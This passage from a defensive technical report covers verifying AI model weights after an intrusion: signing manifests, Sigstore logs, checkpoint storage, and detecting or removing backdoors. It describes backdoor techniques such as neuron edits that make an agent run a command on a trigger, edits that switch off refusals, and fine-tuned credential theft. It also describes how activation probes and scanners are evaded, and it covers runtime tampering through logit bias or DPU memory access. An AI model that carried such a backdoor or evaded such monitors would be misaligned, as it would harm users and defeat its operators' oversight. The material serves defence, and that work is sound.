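The roots differ, so something has changed. The values for shards 1 and 2 agree, so the change must be in the other half, and one more comparison finds it in shard 3. A 1-terabyte model divides into a million 1-megabyte pieces, and finding one changed piece takes about 20 such steps.

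A million SHA-256 digests take up only 32 megabytes, so an operator who kept them all can compare the old and new lists without a Merkle tree. The tree's main advantage is that its root is only 32 bytes, short enough to print out and lock in a drawer. A server that holds a tenth of the model can also check its part against the root without having the rest of the model.

Safetensors, a newer format that stores only numbers and their descriptions, can help investigators locate a change because each file begins with a list of where each block of weights starts and ends, which shows which layer a changed piece belongs to. A substituted model would differ from the original almost everywhere, but a targeted edit can be tiny. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes BadEngram, an experimental backdoor by Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research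 of Europe that changed about 0.02% of a model's parameters. In the trillion-parameter example, that would be 200 megabytes. The digest comparison would detect the edit whether those bytes were all together, changing about 200 of the million pieces, or scattered at random, changing nearly every piece.

### The OpenSSF signing format

With a common manifest format, one program can check models from many publishers. One such format is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that one signature covers the whole set of files, including weights, configuration, tokenizers and datasets. The Coalition for Secure AI prefers this to signing each file separately, because separately signed files can end up mismatched. For example, an intruder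 could combine last year's tokenizer with this year's weights, and both signatures would be valid.

An OMS signature is a single file with several layers. The innermost is the manifest, which pairs each model file's path with its digest. For extremely large files, it can give digests of portions instead. The signing program puts the manifest into a canonical form, with a fixed order and layout, so the same files always produce the same text. It can also compute a root digest, so other records, such as SLSA provenance, can refer to the model by one value. The program then writes the manifest as an in-toto statement, the kind of record in-toto uses for software builds.

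The statement and its signature go into a DSSE envelope. The signature covers both the content and a label for its type, so nobody can pass the same bytes off as a different kind of record. The Sigstore bundle wraps the envelope and adds what a verifier needs to check the signature, such as the signer's certificate. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* notes that publishers can keep the bundle beside the model's other files. They don't have to alter the model to sign it.

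A publisher can sign with an ordinary key pair, a company's own certificates or Sigstore. The software that implements the format, *model-signing 1.1.1*, also supports PKCS #11 devices, which keep the key in separate hardware. An intruder on the signing machine generally can't copy the key from the device, but may be able to use it to sign files while they have access.

### Sigstore identities and the public log

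Sigstore replaces the long-lived signing key with an identity, like an email address or an automated build job. The signer logs in through an identity provider such as Google. The signing program creates a new key pair and sends the public key, with proof of the login, to Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio. Fulcio returns a certificate that links the key to the identity and expires after ten minutes. The program signs the manifest, records the signature in a public log called Rekor, and discards the private key.

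The verifier has to specify the signer's expected identity and the identity provider that should have vouched for it. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced version 1.0 of the signing software, gives an example command that takes both. If a verifier accepted any valid Sigstore signature, anyone with an email account could sign an altered model and it would pass verification.

Rekor stores its entries in a Merkle tree, so it can prove that the log contains a signature without sending the whole log. Suppose the four shard digests in the manifest column above were log entries. To show that entry 377 is in the tree with root 523, Rekor sends 861 and 175. The verifier hashes 377 with 861 to get 995, then 175 with 995 to get 523. For a log with a billion entries, the proof contains about 30 digests, less than a kilobyte.

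The log's operator signs the root as the tree grows. Anyone who saved an old root can ask for a similar proof that the current tree still contains all the old entries, so the operator can't remove an old entry or insert a new one among them without detection. The operator could in principle show different trees to different people, so outside observers compare the roots they receive.

A logged signature has an independent date, which a manifest alone can't provide. The log can also expose misuse, so PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* advises signers to monitor it for entries under their own identity. If an entry appears under a developer's name on a day when the developer signed nothing, someone else has used that identity. But the log doesn't block the signature, so a customer who checks the model before anyone notices the misuse will accept it.

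Some companies won't want a public record of when they finish unreleased models. OMS also works with a private Sigstore installation, but that installation's log may run on the company's own network, where an intruder might reach it.

### Which publishers sign their models?

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to the Coalition for Secure AI. IBM signs its Granite models with a Sigstore identity, although IBM's *Signature verification* calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF says it has integrated OMS with Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site, but describes the work as a prototype. An operator who serves models from other publishers may have to make and sign a manifest on the day of download.

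NVIDIA's catalogue includes models that other companies trained, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the example used in NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*. NVIDIA's signature shows that NVIDIA published those files, but does not show that they are the files Meta released. NVIDIA's inference software automatically compares downloaded files with checksums, but users have to check the signature themselves.

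Users following the instructions download the model, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate from the same service, so anyone who controlled that service could replace all three. An operator who saved the certificate before the compromise window, or can confirm it by another route, doesn't have this problem.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature doesn't rule out a stolen key, or a model that was already unsound when its publisher signed it.

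Suppose an intruder steals an ordinary signing key on 10 July, alters a checkpoint and signs a new manifest dated 3 July. The signature is valid, so unless the genuine signatures have independent dates, the operator can't tell which signatures predate the theft and has to distrust everything signed with that key. If a public log recorded the genuine signatures, the operator can still trust those logged before 10 July. The operator revokes the key, checks the files signed later against other evidence, and signs them again with a new key.

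Sigstore's keys expire too quickly to be worth stealing, but an attacker who takes over a developer's login, or a build system that signs automatically, can get a new certificate whenever they want. At Hugging Face, the agents took a key that let them issue valid identity tokens. If a company's signing service accepted such tokens, whoever held the key could sign models under another identity.

A signed manifest is safe from forgery even when stored beside the weights, but an intruder can still delete it, so the checking program has to treat a missing signature as a failure. An intruder could also restore an older release of the model with its genuine signature. For example, the version tag in NVIDIA's Llama example ends in "tool-calling-fix", and if NVIDIA also signed a version without the fix, that version would pass the check too. The operator therefore needs a separate record of which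 root digest belongs in each deployment. NVIDIA's instructions read the version tag from a file inside the container, so the tag is only as reliable as the container.

Someone can also tamper with a model before it is signed. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing as early as possible, because a malicious or compromised insider could alter the model between the end of training and publication. It suggests signing again at publication. The publisher then has to explain any difference between the two manifests. The coalition cites SolarWinds as an example of a leaked signing key, but the attack is a better example of tampering before signing.

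### Converted copies

Inference servers often use a converted copy of a model, and conversion changes the digest. One such conversion, quantising, stores each weight with fewer bits. For example, to fit the weights 0.12, −0.50 and 0.31 into whole numbers from −127 to 127, a program can divide each by 0.50/127, about 0.00394, and round the results to 30, −127 and 79. Nobody can recover the exact original weights from these numbers, since a weight of 0.119 would also have become 30.

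Merging permanently adds an adapter's changes to the weights, or combines several models into one. Resharding rearranges the same weights into different files, for example, to suit eight GPUs instead of four. This changes the files' digests but not the weights. To avoid this mismatch, the operator can compute a digest for each named block of weights instead of each file. These digests stay the same if the resharding program moves whole blocks. If it splits a block, the operator has to join the parts before hashing them.

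For a quantised or merged model, the operator first verifies the original and then repeats the conversion on a clean machine, with the same program version and settings. If the conversion is deterministic, an unaltered file should match the new one bit for bit. But some quantisation methods run sample texts through the model to decide how to round, and the result can vary slightly between GPUs. Some programs also write a date or version number into the file, which changes its digest but not the weights.

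A mismatch of this kind needn't delay recovery, because the operator can replace the suspect copy with the new one made from a verified original. The comparison can still help show whether the intruder altered the old copy, and so whether past answers were reliable. The operator should run the usual quality tests on the new copy, because it may not be identical, and sign it in a record that includes the original's root digest. The Coalition for Secure AI calls this signature chaining, and it lets a later investigator trace each converted copy back to its source.

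### Checkpoints from an unfinished training run

A training run periodically saves a checkpoint with new weights, so nobody can know the checkpoint's digest in advance. If an intruder changes the weights in memory before the training program saves them, a manifest made at the time of saving will record the digest of the altered weights.

The operator can at least make later changes detectable. Each time the program saves a checkpoint, it can send the digests to an append-only log outside the cluster. The digests should cover everything the program needs to resume training. Besides the weights, this includes the optimiser's running averages (which guide the next weight updates and often take up more space than the weights), the position in the training data, and the state of the random number generator.

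Write-once storage preserves the checkpoint as well as its digest. The storage system prevents anyone, ideally even an administrator, from changing or deleting a file until a set date. Files have to be locked for longer than an intrusion might go undetected. If an intruder had been altering checkpoints for eleven weeks, roughly the delay before OpenAI's responders found the administrator-level compromise, a store that kept them for only 30 days would have no clean ones left. Keeping 500 checkpoints of 1 terabyte each takes half a petabyte, while even very detailed manifests for all of them would fit on a memory stick. But the operator needs the stored checkpoints to undo a change, because a manifest can only reveal it.

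Write-once storage preserves poisoned checkpoints as well as good ones. To tell them apart, the operator can use training provenance records, which the Coalition for Secure AI describes as signed claims that a model came from a particular process with particular inputs. If investigators find that someone altered a dataset on 3 June, they can look up every checkpoint trained on it afterwards. The coalition's answer to false claims is that others will stop trusting whoever signed them. That may work between companies, but it helps little if an intruder controlled the machine that wrote the records.

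If training is exactly repeatable, the operator can rerun it on clean machines from one saved checkpoint to the next and compare the digests. The rerun has to use code and data from before the compromise window, or it may reproduce the tampering.

Suppose the window lasted 11 days and the program saved a checkpoint every hour, giving 264 segments. If the intruder altered the weights once, only the segment in which it happened will fail to match, because training continued correctly from the altered weights. Rerunning 26 segments at random has only about a 10% chance of finding the change. To be sure, the operator has to rerun all 264, which takes as much computing as repeating the 11 days of training from the last trusted checkpoint. But each segment starts from its own saved checkpoint, so with enough spare machines the operator can run many at once and finish much sooner. This check assumes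 that the training was exactly repeatable, which it seldom is on large GPU clusters.

### When there is no manifest

An operator who never made a manifest may still have a record that can replace one. Many model repositories use Git with the Git LFS extension, which replaces each large file with a short pointer containing the file's SHA-256 digest. Git computes each version's identifier from its contents, including the pointers, so an identifier in an old deployment log also identifies the exact weights, provided the intruder could not have altered the log. Another company that downloaded the same release before the compromise window could also compute digests from its copy.

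In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance on the risks of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Microsoft announced it in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026). According to Help Net Security, the companies advise organisations to "establish provenance before behavior", which means using a signature to confirm that a file is the one its publisher released before testing what the model does. They argue that behavioural testing cannot establish what a file is. If a model has no signature, the organisation should record its integrity as an open risk.

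The guidance is about downloaded models, but checking digests before running tests also makes sense after an intrusion. If the digests match, test results from before the break-in still apply to those weights, and the operator doesn't have to repeat every test. If they don't match, the operator can reject the file without testing it. The companies' later work has concentrated on behaviour. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) describes Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for evaluating a model's risks and reducing them through further training.

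An operator with no trusted digest might compare the suspect model with a similar one. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* describes the Model Provenance Kit, which estimates whether two models share an origin. The kit first compares their architectures. If that doesn't settle the question, it computes five signals from the weights, such as how the numbers that represent different words relate to one another, and combines them into a score between 0 and 1.

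Cisco tested the kit on 111 pairs of models, 55 of them related, and counted a score of 0.70 or more as a match. The kit classified 107 pairs correctly. The reported error rates imply that it missed three related pairs and wrongly matched one unrelated pair. It recognised every ordinary derivative, including fine-tuned models (which had some further training) and quantised ones.

That success makes the kit unsuitable for showing that weights are unaltered. One of its signals is the cosine similarity between the two models' weights, which is 1 for identical weights and about 0 for independently trained ones. Suppose an intruder's change is 1% as large as the weights overall and unrelated to them in direction. The similarity is then

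1 / √(1 + 0.01²) ≈ 0.99995.

The change would have to be slightly larger than the weights to bring this signal below 0.70. A backdoored copy would therefore look closely related to the original. A low score is more informative because it could reveal that an intruder had substituted an unrelated model.

Similarity has limits even as evidence of ancestry. In *Models don't have passports* (2026), Chang, Shah and colleagues, who work for Cisco and VAIL, tested both companies' methods on NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which NVIDIA built from Alibaba's Qwen models. Using Cisco's method, they found the 15 models most similar to each Nemotron model in a catalogue of 184. For Nemotron models with documented Qwen ancestry, Qwen models made up 20.9% of these 15 on average, compared with 12.0% of the catalogue. VAIL's method, which compares the models' outputs on fixed inputs, gave a similar pattern.

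The averages agree with the documented history, but individual models overlap. In Cisco's results, the Qwen share ranged from 7% to 33% both for models built from Qwen and for models NVIDIA trained from scratch. An operator with one model of unknown origin couldn't tell from this figure which group it belonged to. Chang and colleagues also note that models can resemble each other because they share training data, an architecture or a tokenizer, and they treat similarity as a reason to investigate a model's origin further, not as proof of it.

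## Can a tampered model be recognised without a trusted copy?

If an operator has no digest from before the intrusion and can't find a clean copy of the model, they have to examine the suspect file itself, perhaps alongside a related model. Several methods can find particular kinds of tampering this way, but none can show that a model hasn't been tampered with.

### How small can a harmful change be?

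A language model's layers contain thousands of neurons, small units that respond to patterns in the text and make certain next words more likely. Some hardly ever respond, and removing them would barely affect the model's answers. Zeng, Severi and colleagues showed in *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) that an attacker can repurpose these neurons. Their attack, Lazarus, requires write access to the weights but not to the agent software or the machine that runs the model. The edited neurons make the model output a short command when a chosen trigger appears in the text, and an agent would then execute that command.

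Nemotron-Terminal-8B is an NVIDIA model with eight billion weights that works through a command line. Changing seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in its last layer made it produce the command in at least 98.8% of the test cases that contained the trigger. Each neuron has three lists of weights. If each list has 4,096 entries, which is typical for a model of this size, seven neurons have about 86,000 weights, or 0.001% of the model. TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* describes another demonstration on this model, which changed ten neurons and used an ordinary "connection refused" error as the trigger.

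The tests don't establish how often a complete attack would succeed. In most of them, the command only printed a harmless phrase, and the researchers checked whether the model predicted it in recorded sessions, not whether an agent ran it. Lazarus was also less reliable on a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, where editing six neurons made the model produce the command in 83.7% of cases with the same kind of trigger. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that Microsoft hasn't seen attackers use the technique. But attackers may not need much expertise, because an AI agent, Claude Code, found the central idea after a researcher asked it whether someone could backdoor a model without retraining it.

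Some newer models have a built-in memory, a large table of learned values that they look up while processing text. In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) changed only the weights that feed this memory into the rest of the model. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, these were 32.8 million of 176 billion weights, the 0.02% mentioned earlier. They wanted the model to stop refusing harmful requests whenever the prompt contained a meaningless code. With the code, the edited models complied with 47.8% of 115 harmful requests from one benchmark, compared with 0.9% without it, and with 64% of 50 from another, compared with none. The memory table and the main body of the model were unchanged, so an operator with trusted digests for only those parts would have found nothing wrong.

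ProjectDiscovery, a security-software company, altered a model by fine-tuning, which can shift weights throughout the model. It used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a public dataset and a rented GPU, according to Help Net Security. When the company ran the altered model through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a trigger phrase caused the model to send out the coding project's credentials. ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned* points out that many people already download models that strangers have edited, often to remove their ability to refuse requests. Changed weights in such a model aren't suspicious in themselves.

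### Why do ordinary tests miss a backdoor?

A backdoored model can score almost as well as the original on benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, the original Qwen3.6-27B completed 41 of 88 tasks, and two versions edited with Lazarus each completed 37. Each model attempted each task only once, so a gap of four could easily be chance. Fogel and colleagues' edited model answered 84 of 100 factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original.

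To see the hidden behaviour, a tester has to include the trigger. If it occurs in a fraction *q* of test prompts, the chance that *n* independent tests include it at least once is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If a trigger occurs in one prompt in a billion, a million tests have about a 0.1% chance of including it. Raising that chance to 95% would take about three billion tests, which would cost $3 million at a tenth of a cent each.

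The code in one of the BadEngram tests consisted of three letters and four digits. Even testers who knew this format would have 26³ × 10⁴, or about 176 million, codes to try. A date can be even harder to test for. If the trigger is the first day of 2027, *q* is zero until that day unless the testers change the date the model sees.

A prompt that contains the trigger may still not reveal the backdoor. The edited Qwen3.8-Flash-Next complied with only about half of the harmful requests when the code was present, and a tester who added the code to a harmless question might notice nothing. If the backdoor works in a fraction *s* of the prompts that contain its trigger, the formula should use *qs* in place of *q*.

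Testers are much more likely to hit a trigger that occurs in normal use. The Lazarus experiments used strings that appeared in about half of the agent sessions, to provide enough cases to measure. Ten random sessions would have only a 0.1% chance of missing such a string. An attacker would choose something rarer, but if they can't get their own text into the model's input, they have to choose a trigger that will appear there anyway. The operator can look for it by replaying real requests in an isolated environment with fake credentials. If one request in 10,000 contains the trigger, 100,000 replayed requests are 99.995% likely to include it.

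A backdoor may also activate by accident. When Zeng and colleagues let the edited Nemotron model write freely, it produced the command in about three of 2,169 sessions without the trigger (0.14%). An operator who logged every command might notice these.

The trigger may be a general context rather than a phrase. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a post by another security company, AISLE, describes a backdoor of this kind planted in five models. The model detects the context from many small cues, so searching prompts for a suspicious string would find nothing.

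### Comparison with a related model

Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires comparison with the original weights. An operator without the original may still have a related model they trust, such as the public base model they fine-tuned or an older checkpoint from the same training run. They can subtract its weights from those of the suspect model and see where the two differ.

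According to ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Microsoft advises that legitimate fine-tuning changes weights "broadly and diffusely", whereas implanted neurons involve large changes to a few. Suppose fine-tuning changed each of 12,000 neurons by about 1% and an intruder then changed seven of them by 50%. If the operator sorts the neurons by size of change, those seven will be at the top. BadEngram's changes would stand out differently, because they are all in one small component.

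A backdoor planted by fine-tuning, like ProjectDiscovery's, may leave no such pattern. The blog post *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* argues that it is very difficult, and as far as its author knows impossible, to work out from the weights how fine-tuning changed a model's behaviour. An attacker could pass the differences off as a small improvement or rounding from quantisation.

An operator with successive checkpoints from one run can also measure how much the weights change between them. If the weights usually change by 0.1% an hour and a single layer changes by 2% in one hour, the operator should investigate that hour. But this check won't expose poisoned training data, which alters the weights through ordinary training steps.

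### Searches for unusual weights

Zeng and colleagues also tried to detect Lazarus edits without a clean copy of the model. They collected 114 edited checkpoints and 103 clean ones, and built a detector from five measurements of the last layer. One measures whether any neuron has unusually large weights, and another whether any neuron's output points unusually directly at one word. They fitted the detector on 151 checkpoints and tested it on the other 66. It flagged 32 of the 35 edited ones (91.4%) and 3 of the 31 clean ones (9.7%).

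The samples are small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from about 2% to 26% for the false-positive rate and from about 77% to 98% for the detection rate. All the edited checkpoints were variants of three models with the same kind of edit, and other variants were used to fit the detector, so it might do worse on a different model.

A developer testing 500 checkpoints, one of them tampered with, would get about 48 false alarms at the measured rate, so a flagged checkpoint would have only about a 1 in 50 chance of being the altered one. A pass is more useful. If the operator gives a single checkpoint a 10% chance of containing a Lazarus edit, a pass lowers it to about 1%. But if only half of the possible tampering is of a kind the detector can recognise, a pass lowers the chance of tampering only to about 6%.

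Zeng and colleagues prove that, when the attacker uses one neuron for each piece of the command, every edited neuron must have weights above a certain size. This explains why the detector works. The guarantee for the largest neuron becomes weaker as the number of edited neurons grows, so an attacker who knew about the detector might be able to avoid it by editing more neurons. Zeng and colleagues didn't test the detector against such an attacker or against other kinds of edit.

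### Audits by AI agents

Zeng and colleagues used the same checkpoints to test whether an AI agent could find the edits by itself. They gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 one checkpoint per session, with up to two hours to examine the weights and run the model. The agents had no clean copy and no hints about the attack. They could answer that the checkpoint was tampered with, that it was clean, or that they couldn't tell. "No decision" in the table also includes a few audits that failed.

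| Auditor | Checkpoints | Called tampered | Called clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Both auditors rarely flagged a clean model, so a flag is worth taking seriously. If the chance of a Lazarus edit was 10% before the audit, a flag from Astra raises it to about 89%.

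An undecided result from Astra is stronger evidence that a model is clean than a "clean" verdict from Opus. Astra never called a model clean, but it usually reached a decision when a checkpoint had been edited, so an undecided result lowers the probability of tampering from 10% to 3.0%. A "clean" verdict from Opus lowers it only to 4.7%, because Opus also called 47 edited checkpoints clean. An operator should therefore judge an auditor by its error rates on known cases, not by how confident its answers are.

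Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, criticised Microsoft's advice to use AI agents as auditors. He told ITPro that the article he had read gave no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. Zeng and colleagues' paper gives both rates and the time limit, which answers much of this criticism. Kirkwood also objected that catching experimental edits "does not establish reliable detection against an attacker designing around the scanner." The paper doesn't answer this objection, and the researchers acknowledge that they evaluated their detector only on the family of edits they studied.

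### Probes of internal activations

As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a pattern in them. Zeng and colleagues found that probes could often tell text containing their trigger from other text. But they knew the trigger and could train the probes on examples of it, which an operator usually can't do.

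Researchers at Anthropic found a way around this in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). They trained a probe on general questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, each paired with the answers yes and no. They tested it on models in which they had planted backdoors. In more than 99% of comparisons, a random prompt with the trigger scored higher than a random prompt without it. They cautioned that the signal might be so clear only because of how they planted the backdoors.

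Such a probe can stop a backdoor when the trigger arrives, but it can't show beforehand that the model has no backdoor. It also has to run on every request. With a million requests a day and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, someone would have to deal with 1,000 false alarms a day.

Probes have performed poorly against attackers who knew about them. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey et al., 2024) describes attacks designed to fool monitors like these. In tests with prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, the monitors' detection rate often fell from 100% to zero, while 90% of the attacks still worked.

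### Reconstructing the trigger

Models trained on poisoned examples tend to memorise them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner that uses this tendency. It can be used without knowing the trigger or the attacker's intended result (AI News, *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*, 2026).

The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the scanner works. It first gets the model to output text it has memorised, and picks out strings that might be triggers. It then tries each string in a prompt. If the string is a real trigger, the model processes it almost in isolation from the rest of the prompt, and the output becomes much less random. The scanner scores the strings by these signs and returns a ranked list. It doesn't have to recover the exact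 trigger, because approximate versions can also activate a backdoor.

Microsoft says the scanner has a low false-positive rate but works best on backdoors with a fixed output and won't find every kind. It could easily miss the triggers in AISLE's experiment, because they are general contexts rather than specific strings. It may also have trouble with Lazarus, where the attacker edits a handful of neurons directly instead of training the whole model on poisoned text, so there may be no memorised example to extract.

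| Method | Access needed | Clean material needed | Tested against an attacker who knew the method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a related model | Both sets of weights | A trusted base model or older checkpoint | Not by Zeng and colleagues, who recommend it |
| Search for unusual weights | The weights | Other clean models, and known edits for fitting the detector | No |
| Audit by an AI agent | The weights, and a machine to run the model | None | No |
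| Activation probe | Activations while the model runs | None for Anthropic's version | Bailey and colleagues evaded similar probes |
| Trigger reconstruction | The model files | None | Microsoft's announcement reports no such test |

Running several methods helps only if they fail for different reasons, as with host scans. A backdoor that leaves no unusual neurons may still leave memorised text. But a context trigger planted by fine-tuning could escape the weight search, the scanner and perhaps the audit, because it leaves neither a small cluster of odd weights nor a short string to find.

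### A proof that some backdoors can't be found

Better methods may catch more backdoors, but they can't catch all of them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves this for some kinds of classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) supplied by an attacker. The results hold against any efficient test, meaning one whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

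In the black-box case, testers can submit inputs to a classifier and see its answers but can't look inside it. An attacker can take any classifier and add a hidden check for a digital signature. If one part of the input is a valid signature of another part, the tampered classifier gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. Without the attacker's private key, testers can't find a single input on which the two classifiers differ, even if they can query both. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. With a typical signature scheme, finding such an input would take roughly 2¹²⁸ (3 × 10³⁸) attempts.

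In the white-box case, testers have all the weights and the training data, so they might notice the signature check. The paper's proof for this case covers random Fourier features, an older and simpler technique in which the first layer's weights are random and only the last layer learns. The attacker trains the model honestly but draws the random weights from a distribution with a secret structure. To tell them from ordinary random weights, a tester would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors. Cryptographers believe no efficient method can solve it, because such a method would also solve problems that much of modern cryptography relies on. The paper gives a similar result for a simple neural network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

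The white-box proof doesn't cover today's language models, which have dozens of layers that all learn from data. It also assumes that the attacker chose the random weights before training, whereas an intruder in a weight store usually finds a finished model. The black-box result is closer to that situation because it applies to an existing classifier. Under either result, an operator with a trusted digest of the clean file can still detect the tampering. The proofs also don't imply that real attackers' backdoors are this well hidden.

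Later researchers have extended the theory towards modern models. Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) constructed white-box undetectable backdoors for deep neural networks, but the attacker would have to obfuscate the network with a cryptographic technique that is still far too slow for practical use. Draguns and colleagues (2024) used cryptographic circuits to build backdoors into language models, so that even a tester with all the weights can't find an input that activates the backdoor.

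### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An operator may be able to get correct answers from a backdoored model without knowing where the backdoor is. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) proves this for some problems.

Suppose a model should triple any number it receives, but an attacker has changed it to return 99 for 5. An operator who doesn't trust the model can still find the answer for 5 by picking a random number, such as 17, and asking for the answers for 22 (5 + 17) and 17. The model returns 66 and 51, and the difference is 15, the right answer. The attacker can't prepare for this because they don't know which random number the operator will pick. If the attacker also changed the answers for a few other numbers, the operator can repeat this with several random numbers and take the most common result.

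The method works because a simple rule relates the correct answers for different inputs. The proofs cover correct answers that are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to certain others with a simple mathematical structure. Nobody knows a comparable rule for writing a program or summarising a contract.

Rougher methods exist for neural networks, but they lack such proofs. One deletes the neurons that stay quiet on ordinary text and then trains the model a little further. It seems well suited to Lazarus, whose neurons are quiet until the trigger appears, but Zeng and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that a given rule for deleting neurons would remove the command. More safety training isn't dependable either. Microsoft cites work by Anthropic in which a range of safety training methods failed to remove backdoors.

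Replacing only the suspect component is promising when the operator has a clean copy of it. In a small test model with 14.2 million weights, Fogel and colleagues replaced the values that the model retrieved from its memory with clean ones. The backdoor's success rate fell from 96.6% to 0.15%, but they knew which component to replace.

### An older checkpoint, retraining or fewer permissions?

Returning to a checkpoint from before the compromise window is usually the easiest way to fully remove a backdoor. For a public model, the operator can often download the release again. For a company's own model, the last safe checkpoint may be months old and noticeably less capable.

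The operator can then repeat the training that followed that checkpoint, on clean machines and with data from before the window. If the whole model cost $50 million to train and the last stage cost $2 million, repeating only the last stage saves $48 million. Training from scratch makes sense mainly when every checkpoint is in doubt. It removes any edits to the weights, but the new model will still learn from anything the intruder added to the training data. Banerjee and Aarne also cite a study of 24 frontier models in which larger models learned malicious behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data faster than smaller ones.

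Restricting an agent's permissions limits the damage a backdoor can do but doesn't remove it. Zeng and colleagues observe that the harm Lazarus can do depends on the agent's permissions rather than the number of edited neurons. A command that downloads an attacker's program achieves little if the agent can't reach the internet. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft advises giving agents only the permissions they need, running the code they generate in isolation, restricting outgoing traffic, and having a person approve high-impact actions such as running commands.

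An operator can compare these choices using the earlier rule for deciding whether to rebuild a host. Suppose the chance of a backdoor is 4.7% after an audit, and a backdoor in an agent with full permissions would cost $100 million. The expected loss is $4.7 million, so repeating the last stage for $2 million is worthwhile. Training from scratch for $50 million would be worthwhile only if the chance of a backdoor were above 50%. If tighter permissions reduced the possible damage to $5 million, the expected loss would fall to $235,000, and even repeating the last stage would be hard to justify. The calculation leaves out the value of what the agent could no longer do with tighter permissions, which may be most of what customers pay for.

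Permissions also do little to prevent harm from the text a model writes. The backdoor in BadEngram makes a model answer harmful requests, so the operator would need to filter its output. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding agent that adds subtle security flaws to American companies' software, at a rate low enough to look like ordinary mistakes. Isolating that agent wouldn't help for long, because the companies would install the code it wrote.

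Banerjee and Aarne use the term AI control for monitoring a model and blocking harmful actions without first establishing whether the model is sound. An operator could use an older checkpoint to review the suspect model's commands and code, even if the checkpoint is too weak to replace that model, since checking a command is often easier than choosing one. The checkpoint would need a trustworthy history of its own, and it could still miss flaws that only a more capable model would detect.

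## Is the running server using the weights that were checked?

Loading a trusted checkpoint onto a server rearranges the weights and sometimes changes their values, so the digests in the manifest may no longer apply to what is in GPU memory. An intruder who can alter that memory, or the settings around it, can change the model's answers while every file in the weight store still passes its check.

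### What happens after the file check?

Suppose a server runs a 140-gigabyte model on eight GPUs. Its loader, the part of the inference server that reads the checkpoint, puts about 17.5 gigabytes on each GPU. It may also join small matrices into larger ones, reorder the numbers to suit the GPU, merge an adapter into the weights, and round 16-bit numbers to 8 bits. These changes are legitimate, but because of them the operator can't find an intruder's change simply by comparing GPU memory with the checkpoint file.

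The intruder might also change the loader's settings without altering the loader itself. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in their guidance that compressing or merging a model can weaken its built-in protections without hurting its task performance. Switching to a lower-precision number format could therefore make a model less safe while its benchmark scores stay about the same.

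Other settings take effect after the model has used its weights to compute a score for every possible next token. The sampling code turns these scores into probabilities and picks a token. Many servers accept a bias, a number that the sampling code adds to one token's score. Suppose someone asks about chest pain, and the model gives a 90% probability to a token that begins "go to hospital" and 10% to one that begins "stay at home". Adding 4 to the second token's score multiplies its odds by e⁴, or about 55, which raises its probability to 86% without changing the weights, the tokenizer or the user's question.

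The operator needs a trusted record of the runtime settings as well as the files. The record should include the number format, adapters, system prompt, sampling options, safety filters and number of GPUs. These settings can come from a configuration file, the command that starts the server, or the control plane, and one source often overrides another. The operator can have the server write out its final settings at start-up, then compare them with a signed copy of the record. But an altered server could write out the right settings and use different ones, so the comparison is useful only if the server's code is genuine.

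### Changing weights through a DPU or BMC

In an October 2026 demonstration, Eclypsium changed a model's weights while a server was using them. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes NVIDIA as a partner in the demonstration. According to Scripps News, the researchers greatly increased the probability that a model assigned to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, a model on the tampered hardware told a user with chest pain to stay at home. The attack took less than a minute. These individual examples don't establish how often an attacker could get the answer they wanted.

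The attacker generally needs network access to the server's DPU or BMC, and certain security settings have to be off. The DPU can then reach the host's memory without involving the main processor. This is called direct memory access, and ordinary network cards routinely use it to deliver data quickly. Security software on the host may not detect the change, because no program on the host made it.

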